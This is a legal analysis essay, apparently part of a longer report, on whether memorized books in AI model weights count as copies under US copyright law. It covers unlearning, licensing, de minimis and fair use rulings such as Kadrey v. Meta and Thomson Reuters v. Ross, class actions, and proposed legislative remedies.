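Removing one memorized book from a model, which researchers call unlearning, seems more proportionate than deleting the whole model. But Lemley and Cooper consider it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to do completely. Nobody knows exactly which weights to change, and changing them can damage the model's unrelated abilities.

A developer can train the model further until it stops producing the book, but this may only hide the text, as it did in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

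Whether hiding the text is enough to fix a model depends on how the court defines a copy. Under the functional test, a developer could fix future versions just by making the book hard to extract. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's broader definition, the model could still contain a copy. Either way, the developer would still be liable for the copies it had already made.

Retraining the model without the book is more reliable, but it means paying to build the model again. It may not remove everything either, since a model trained without *Beloved* could still learn the novel's most famous lines from websites.

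Lemley and Cooper doubt that any method would let developers avoid memorization entirely, and they warn that trying might harm the model. They cite Sag's view that there is "no hard-edged distinction between memorization and learning".

### Licensing, and finding out what to license

A developer could pay for permission instead, but it can't tell before training which works the model will memorize, so to be safe it would have to license every work it trains on. Lemley and Cooper don't think this is feasible. They rely on Pamela Samuelson, who argues that each book adds such a small and uncertain amount to a model's value that the cost of making the deals rules out licensing.

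The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, disagrees. Its brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI argues that "robust licensing markets for AI training exist". This doesn't fully answer Samuelson. A developer can license thousands of titles in one deal with a large publisher, but that doesn't help it find and pay the owner of every blog post and out-of-print novel in its dataset.

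A developer could save money by licensing only the memorized works, but it would have to find them first. Lemley and Cooper say that testing every work in a model's training data is not computationally feasible. The 200-book study needed more than a year of time on a GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models) to test about 0.1% of Books3. At that rate, a single GPU would need more than 1,000 years to test the whole collection, which is only a small fraction of Llama's training data.

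But a large company with 10,000 such chips could finish in five or six weeks. Cooper and colleagues began a new test every 10 characters. Beginning one every 100 characters would cut the work by about nine-tenths, though it would miss some passages. Testing the rest of the training data would take far longer, and the company would then have to match each memorized passage with its owner. Individual authors are in a much worse position because they lack the chips and, for closed models, access to the probabilities.

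### The *de minimis* defence

Courts excuse trivial copying as *de minimis*. Defendants usually argue that they took very little of the work, and that argument could protect a developer whose model has memorized only a short passage from a book.

Lemley and Cooper suggest a bolder version of this argument for models that have memorized more. A court may treat copying as trivial when a picture appears briefly in the background of a film, even if the whole picture is there, because an ordinary viewer wouldn't notice it. One court ruled this way on a pinball machine in the background of a scene. By analogy, the copy of a novel in a model might be trivial if extracting it takes a thousand attempts, or if a product's filters keep it from users.

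They acknowledge that this would extend the doctrine. They also cite a study of *de minimis* cases by Jessica Silbey and Samantha Zyontz, who found that the argument usually fails.

Lemley and Cooper write that courts have not yet considered whether an inaccessible copy is a *de minimis* use. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar question in *Bell v. Wilmott Storage Services* (2021). A company had left a photograph on its server, where people could find it only by entering the exact address or searching for that image. The trial judge found this use trivial, but the appeals court disagreed because the company had copied the entire photograph. A developer sued in California would have to distinguish that case, perhaps by arguing that a novel behind a filter is much harder to reach than a picture with a web address.

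The defence would also add little to the functional test. If a book takes thousands of attempts to extract, the model contains no copy under that test, and the developer needs no defence. The defence would matter mainly for books that are easy to extract from the weights but hard to get from the finished product. That could help OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta, because anyone can run Llama without a filter.

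### The rulings on training

Fair use is the most important defence. US courts have so far applied it to the copies that developers make for training, but not separately to copies in the weights.

| Case | System | Ruling on training | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Claude language models | Fair use (June 2025) | The parties agreed to settle in 2025 |
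| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Llama language models | Fair use on the evidence presented (June 2025) | The authors have asked for permission to appeal |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | A legal search engine | Not fair use (February 2025, affirmed September 2026) | Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case |

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup did not extend fair use to Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those books, so an appeals court is unlikely to review his ruling on training.

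Judge Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he reasoned that the authors therefore had to win decisively on harm to their market, and they had no evidence of it. Ta-Nehisi Coates, Junot Díaz, Laura Lippman and the other authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). Chhabria does not appear to have ruled on that request. He still had the case on 28 October, when he took over three later suits against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

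The only federal appeals court to rule on fair use and AI training so far reached the opposite conclusion. Ross Intelligence wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Ross hired a company to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments that answered it, some better than others. The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, and the trial judge found that they had copied 2,243 headnotes.

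The Third Circuit affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner. Ross petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*.

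Lemley and Cooper's remark that only district courts have ruled on training is therefore out of date. The Third Circuit's decision binds trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not the California and New York courts hearing the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

Commentators disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) sides with rightsholders, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Developers of language models can point out that Ross's system found passages in existing judgments and did not generate new text.

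That difference does not help developers on every point. Ross's search engine showed users judgments, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes, but the court still found the use unfair. A developer in the Third Circuit therefore can't rely only on users never seeing the copied text, although that is central to the fair use argument for copies in the weights.

### Fair use and the copy in the weights

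Lemley and Cooper argue that the reasons for excusing training also apply to a memorized book that a model never outputs. Such a book only influences the model's language when it writes other things. This use is likely to be as transformative as training, and they think its effects on the market are similar.

The copy in the weights differs from the copy in the dataset because the model is usually a commercial product or the basis of one. The Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. Goldsmith also licensed her photographs to magazines. The Court held that the shared purpose and the commercial licence counted against fair use.

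Lemley and Cooper overstate *Warhol* when they describe it as presuming that commercial uses are unfair. The majority treated commercial purpose as one consideration and weighed it against how different the new purpose is, so a developer with a strongly transformative purpose can still win. But the Copyright Alliance argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the older fair use decisions that OpenAI and Microsoft cite.

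A plaintiff could also argue that the developer did not need this copy. A model has to process a novel's text during training to learn from it, but it may not need to be able to reproduce the novel afterwards. The developer could reply with Sag's point that memorization and learning can't be cleanly separated. That reply is weaker for bestsellers, because a court might ask why the developer didn't remove more of the duplicate passages that make them easy to memorize.

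The fiercest dispute is about market harm. If a model gives people a free substitute for a novel, it harms the author in a way that courts already recognise. Rightsholders also want courts to recognise market dilution, in which a model floods the market with competing works that do not infringe copyright. A romance novelist might lose sales to thousands of AI-written romances even though none of them copies her books.

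The Copyright Office accepted this theory in 2025. Lemley and Cooper reject it, writing, "That is not the law." They cite *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a case about a program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. The Ninth Circuit treated the program as a legitimate competitor and held that Sony's resulting losses did not rule out fair use. In *EFF to Courts* (2026), Noble and McSherry, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise argue that copyright should promote new markets and creators, not protect established companies.

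The law is less settled than Lemley and Cooper's sentence suggests. Judge Alsup rejected the dilution theory in *Bartz*. Two days later, Judge Chhabria endorsed it in *Kadrey* and thought it would often defeat fair use, but the plaintiffs had not supported it with evidence. An appeal in *Kadrey* could let the Ninth Circuit choose between the two views.

Dilution does not depend on memorization, however. AI-written romances compete with a novelist's books whether or not the model can recite those books. If a court accepts the dilution theory, it could find that the training itself was not fair use and might never need to decide whether the weights contain a copy.

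Evidence about the weights matters more to the claim that a model substitutes for the book. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria relied on testing in which Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. The later matched comparison found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 31% of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although much of that text may be too improbable to extract. A judge with such evidence might see the risk of substitution differently. The risk is greatest for an open-weight model that can reproduce a whole novel. Even then, a developer could answer that few people would extract a book from a model when pirated ebooks are easier to find.

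### Whether anyone chose to make the copy

Lemley and Cooper mention another possible defence in a footnote. US courts hold a defendant directly liable only if its own conduct caused the copying, a requirement they call volition. In *Cartoon Network*, the Second Circuit held that customers using a cable company's remote recording service, not the company, made the recordings. A developer could similarly argue that it never decided to make the copy in the weights, and that the memorized book was a by-product of trying to build a model that writes well.

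No court appears to have ruled on this argument. Its obvious weakness is that volition concerns who caused a copy, not whether anyone wanted it. The cable company could point to a customer who pressed a button, but a developer can't point to anyone else, because it chose the training data and ran the training. Developers also know that their models will memorize some of that data, even if they can't predict which books. The defence is weaker still for a company that downloads the finished weights, because it copies the file deliberately.

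### Why class actions are difficult

Authors often bring AI copyright claims as class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of thousands. In July 2026, textbook authors filed a proposed class action over the training of Llama, as Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training* reports. A judge has to approve the class before the case can proceed as a class action. If the plaintiffs want damages, they must generally show that the questions common to all class members outweigh those that differ between members.

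Judge Alsup approved a class in *Bartz* for owners of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. Anthropic had done much the same thing with every book, and lists of the downloaded files showed which books were involved. A claim about the use of books in training can also be much the same for every book, but a claim that the model itself is a copy varies, because Lemley and Cooper's answer depends on the model and the work.

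For each book, a court would have to decide how much the model had memorized, whether those passages were protected and how easily someone could extract them. The evidence of market harm could also differ from book to book. The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class. Testers could not extract Kadrey's novel, so an author in his position would have trouble representing an author in Rowling's position.

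Plaintiffs could try to solve this by defining the class through a measurement. The class might include every registered book for which a named model reached a stated coverage in a stated test, so that one experiment would identify all the members. The parties would then fight over the test. Measured coverage of *Beloved* depends so heavily on prompt length that the choice of length could decide whether Toni Morrison's publisher belonged to the class. The plaintiffs would also need a separate test for each model.

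Without a class action, the owner of a heavily memorized bestseller could still afford to sue alone. But an author whose book is memorized only in fragments might recover as little as $750, which would probably not cover the cost of expert evidence.

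## Whether the law should look only at outputs

Lemley and Cooper predict that the law will adopt the functional test, but they do not recommend it. Cooper presented the argument at a Berkeley symposium in April 2026. According to notes by the Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (*Panel 5*, 2026), Cooper did not love the conclusion but thought the evidence led to it.

They would prefer a rule based only on whether a model generates infringing output, not on what it contains. Suppose Meta publishes Llama 3.1 70B, a thousand companies download it, and one employee somewhere has it print *1984*. Under the functional test, Meta and all thousand companies have copied the novel, whereas under an output rule only the copy the employee printed would matter.

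Lemley and Cooper object to making companies liable for text nobody may ever see, and to the heavier burden on open-weight developers. A rule that looked only at outputs would also be easier to apply. A judge would compare a page of output with a page of the book, as judges in copyright cases often do, and nobody would have to argue about beam search or count attempts.

### Deleting one word from the Copyright Act

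Lemley and Cooper's first remedy is to delete "reproduced" from the Act's test of whether a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" from an object. They think this would stop models from counting as copies, while output that resembles a book could still infringe.

The deletion probably wouldn't achieve that, because the remaining words would still cover a work that people can perceive "with the aid of a machine or device". With the right software, someone who gives Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters of the first Harry Potter book can read nearly all of it on a screen. A drive holding a PDF is a copy, even though someone who opens the PDF sees an image that a program has just drawn. This weakens the objection that the Llama user perceives the output, which is a new copy, and not the text in the weights.

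The word "can" causes more trouble because it makes the definition depend on what is possible rather than what happens. To get the result Lemley and Cooper want, Congress would have to require that a copy actually reach someone. That would affect much more than models. A pirate with a warehouse of unsold DVDs would not yet have infringed. Developers could copy books into training datasets without needing a fair use defence, as long as nobody read the files, which would settle the largest dispute in AI copyright in their favour. And because the same definitions determine which works get copyright, an unpublished novel in a drawer might lose its protection unless Congress wrote a separate definition for infringement.

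Congress could instead leave the definitions alone and add an exception for model weights. It did something similar in 1998, when it kept the definition of a copy but allowed repair technicians to load software by switching on a computer, which the court in *MAI* had held to be infringement.

Matthew Sag has proposed another amendment, which Tushnet (2026) records in *Panel 6*. It would add to the fair use section that copying is highly transformative if its purpose is to extract unprotected information or to perform a computing task that does not use the work's expression. Judges would still weigh the other factors. Another law professor, Jessica Litman, suggested that he avoid fair use because the word "transformative" attracts unnecessary opposition. Sag's amendment would help developers more with training than with memorized books. If a model retains a novel's sentences, the author can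 argue that the developer took expression as well as information.

### Whether Congress would improve the Act

Lemley and Cooper fear that Congress would make the Act worse if it reopened the basic definitions, given its present membership and the power of industry lobbyists. They give no examples, but the law professor Lawrence Lessig does in *Zombie Copyright* (2026). He argues that the 1976 Act was meant for commercial businesses and came to regulate almost everyone by accident, because digital technology makes a copy at nearly every step. Even emailing a photograph to a friend creates several. When Congress later adapted the law to the internet, record labels and Hollywood had effective lobbyists and the public had few.

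This history supports both the case against using "copy" as the trigger for liability and the doubts about Congress, but it applies better to some defendants than to others. A small firm that installs Llama to summarise its emails resembles the person with the photograph. Meta, a commercial company that trained its models on pirated books, is closer to the businesses Congress had in mind in 1976.

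Speakers at a Stanford conference in April 2026 also doubted that Congress could do this well. According to Tushnet's notes, *Commemorating 50 Years of the 1976 Copyright Act, Stanford Law School* (2026), William Fisher of Harvard said that the Act has grown piece by piece, and only where the major interest groups agreed. He and three other scholars have drafted a complete replacement. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office when it issued its 2025 document on AI training, found it hard to imagine the long negotiations behind the 1976 Act happening today.

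Congress has sometimes fixed problems in copyright law. At the Berkeley symposium, Vanderbilt law professor Daniel Gervais mentioned the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which created a blanket licence after streaming services had failed to identify and pay many songwriters. But that law gave copyright owners a better way to collect money. An output rule would take a claim away from them, so publishers would presumably want something in return.

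### Stretching the cases on momentary copies

The second remedy needs no legislation, because judges could extend the decisions holding that a few seconds of buffering does not create a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper find a broader principle in those decisions, that a brief embodiment is not a copy if it only helps to produce something else and nobody can perceive or use it on its own. They see a parallel with model weights, which matter to users only because of what the model generates. They also cite an April 2026 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, which they read as holding that streaming creates no copy even though it needs temporary files.

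The obvious difficulty, as they acknowledge, is that weights last for years, while buffers last only seconds. A judge who extended the buffer cases to weights would have to disregard the short duration that made buffers exempt.

The cable company's system in *Cartoon Network* used buffers, but it also stored complete recordings on the company's servers until customers wanted to watch them. The Second Circuit treated those recordings as copies and asked only who had made them. Weights sit on a server until someone sends a prompt, so they are much more like the recordings than the buffers. A judge in California would also have to deal with the broad ruling in *MAI*.

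The 2013 Ninth Circuit remark about stored material "that no one could access" gives Lemley and Cooper some support. It might apply to a closed model whose filters reliably block a book, but it does not apply to Llama, because anyone can download the weights and run them. Lemley and Cooper's suggestion that judges treat unobservable copies as *de minimis* has the same limit.

So neither remedy works as described. Lemley and Cooper say that both would require changing the law, but they underestimate how much it would have to change.

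### The claim that copyright already works this way

Other scholars think no change is necessary. Haviv and colleagues argue that copyright governs the reproduction and distribution of protected expression, "not internal representations or latent influence". They would judge a model by its outputs, asking whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity persists across different prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original.

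Looking only at outputs catches some infringement that a test for memorization misses. For example, an image generator can draw a recognisable Super Mario in a scene that appears in no training picture. It also ignores memorized material that copyright may not protect, such as a standard mannequin in clothing advertisements. Haviv and colleagues say memorization often involves such material. Lemley and Cooper agree that it sometimes does, but point to the many creative works that researchers have extracted word for word.

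These are good reasons to examine outputs when a plaintiff complains about outputs, but they don't rule out that a model holding a novel is also a copy of it. Haviv and colleagues argue that it isn't, partly on the grounds that courts have cared about whether people can retrieve a work, and not just about whether the information is present. But a test of whether people can retrieve the work resembles the functional test, and Llama returns the first Harry Potter book from a very short prompt.

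Haviv and colleagues also rely on the volition requirement. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a court held that an internet provider had not caused copying merely because its system automatically made temporary copies of material a user had posted. They argue that a model likewise holds data from which a user can make an infringing copy with further deliberate effort. That effort makes the user responsible, at most, for the output, not for the weights.

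Oren Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, starts from the purpose of copyright. In *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* (2024), he argues that copyright protects expression, and that a copy whose expression nobody will ever enjoy is an "irrelevant physical fact". He compares making such a copy to using a book as a doorstop. In another of his examples, a machine lands on the dark side of the moon and prints a poem that nobody will see.

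Bracha writes mainly about the copies that developers make for training. He accepts that they meet the Act's definition of a copy, but denies that this is enough for infringement. Judges already require substantial similarity and volition, although the Act mentions neither. They also disregard facts and ideas when they decide whether a defendant took too much. Bracha says that at that stage they should also disregard copying that is completely detached from the work's expressive value.

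Lemley and Cooper sympathise with both arguments as policy but doubt that either describes US law. The "communicative function" theory holds that an object counts as a copy only if it communicates the work to people. Courts have generally rejected it, though the treatise writer Jay Dratler observes that it keeps coming back. In *Williams Electronics v. Artic* (1982), for example, a company that sold copied video game chips argued that a copy must be intelligible to human beings. The Third Circuit disagreed because the Copyright Act covers works that people perceive with the help of a machine.

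Lemley and Cooper add that copyright protects letters even if they were never published. They cite *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), in which the novelist J. D. Salinger stopped a biographer from quoting his unpublished letters. They reason that because the Copyright Act uses the same definitions for protection and infringement, an infringing copy need not communicate anything either.

Salinger's letters are a weak example because his correspondents had read them and the biographer wanted to publish parts of them. The case shows that copyright can protect a work before publication, but it does not show that a copy nobody can read infringes. Bracha does not require publication, or even proof that anyone has read a copy.

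*Sega* is better evidence for Lemley and Cooper, because later courts followed it in treating such copies as infringing unless fair use excused them. Bracha acknowledges this "uniform pattern" but argues that the courts were wrong. Bracha's argument is therefore better read as a proposal to correct the law than as a description of what courts now do.

Bracha's theory might not protect every model, even if a court adopted it. Bracha explains that a bootlegger with a stock of unsold copies still infringes, because copyright would be ineffective if owners had to prove that people had enjoyed each copy. The theory exempts copying that "structurally and in principle" gives nobody access to the expression. A training file that only a computer reads fits that description, but the weights of Llama 3.1 70B don't, at least for Harry Potter, because people can use them to read the book. For weights,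 the theory could therefore lead to much the same results as the functional test.

### The case for treating weights as copies

The bootlegger example is also the best argument for rightsholders. Once Meta has published its weights, anyone can generate *1984* on a private computer, with no filter and no record that the publisher could inspect. If the law looked only at outputs, the publisher would have to find these people one by one. If the weights count as a copy, the publisher can act against Meta for distributing them.

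An output rule might still protect publishers if developers were liable for what their users generate. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics that appeared on users' screens. In the United States, a developer could argue, as Haviv and colleagues do, that the user made the copy. The publisher would then have to show that the developer was liable for contributing to the user's infringement. That has become harder since the Supreme Court's recent decision in *Cox v. Sony*, about an internet provider whose customers shared pirated music. At the Stanford conference, Perlmutter said the decision had thrown out decades of copyright law with little analysis and would affect far more than cases like it. If she is right, an output rule could leave publishers with no practical claim against the developer of an open-weight model.

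This also answers the complaint that open-weight developers would face more liability for no good reason. OpenAI can stop its models from outputting a novel by changing a filter, but Meta can't change the copies of Llama that other people have already downloaded. Open weights also have benefits that weigh against greater liability. Most of the detailed measurements of memorization exist only because researchers could examine open-weight models directly.

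Deterrence is another reason to treat a model's weights as copies. If the law looked only at outputs, a company could keep any number of novels in the weights as long as its filters worked, and filters are unreliable. Lemley and Cooper report that researchers got past the content filters of all four commercial systems they tested. If the weights counted as copies, developers would have a stronger reason to remove duplicate passages before training.

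Developers also know that memorization happens. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes a court filing in which music publishers say an internal Anthropic report found that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". The publishers also allege that Anthropic wanted its models to memorize lyrics. The threat of liability could lead developers to reduce memorization even if they can't eliminate it. But they would still have to pay for whatever remained, and cautious developers might remove material that makes their models useful.

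Authors Alliance would rather let models memorize more. It argues that people can do more with models that retain a wide range of material, and that the law should protect private, non-commercial uses. It also argues that an isolated passage, like a snippet in Google Books, doesn't compete with the book. This last argument is persuasive for most of the 200 books in the study by Cooper and colleagues, from which models produced only fragments, but much less so for a novel that a model can reproduce almost in full.

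Liability for copies in a model's weights could also encourage AI licensing. Gervais, who has argued with three co-authors that weights can be copies, gave the Berkeley symposium an example from photocopying. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences to copy articles, had only modest success until 1994, when the Second Circuit held that Texaco's systematic copying of journal articles was not fair use.

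Sag replied that nobody can trace which works matter to a language model, so the money would have to go to billions of people, including everyone who has posted on social media. He called such a scheme a tax. His objection is strong for training in general but weaker for memorized books, because tests can identify them and many are bestsellers whose publishers are easy to find. But a licence that covered only memorized books would pay Rowling and not Kadrey, although Meta trained its models on novels by both.
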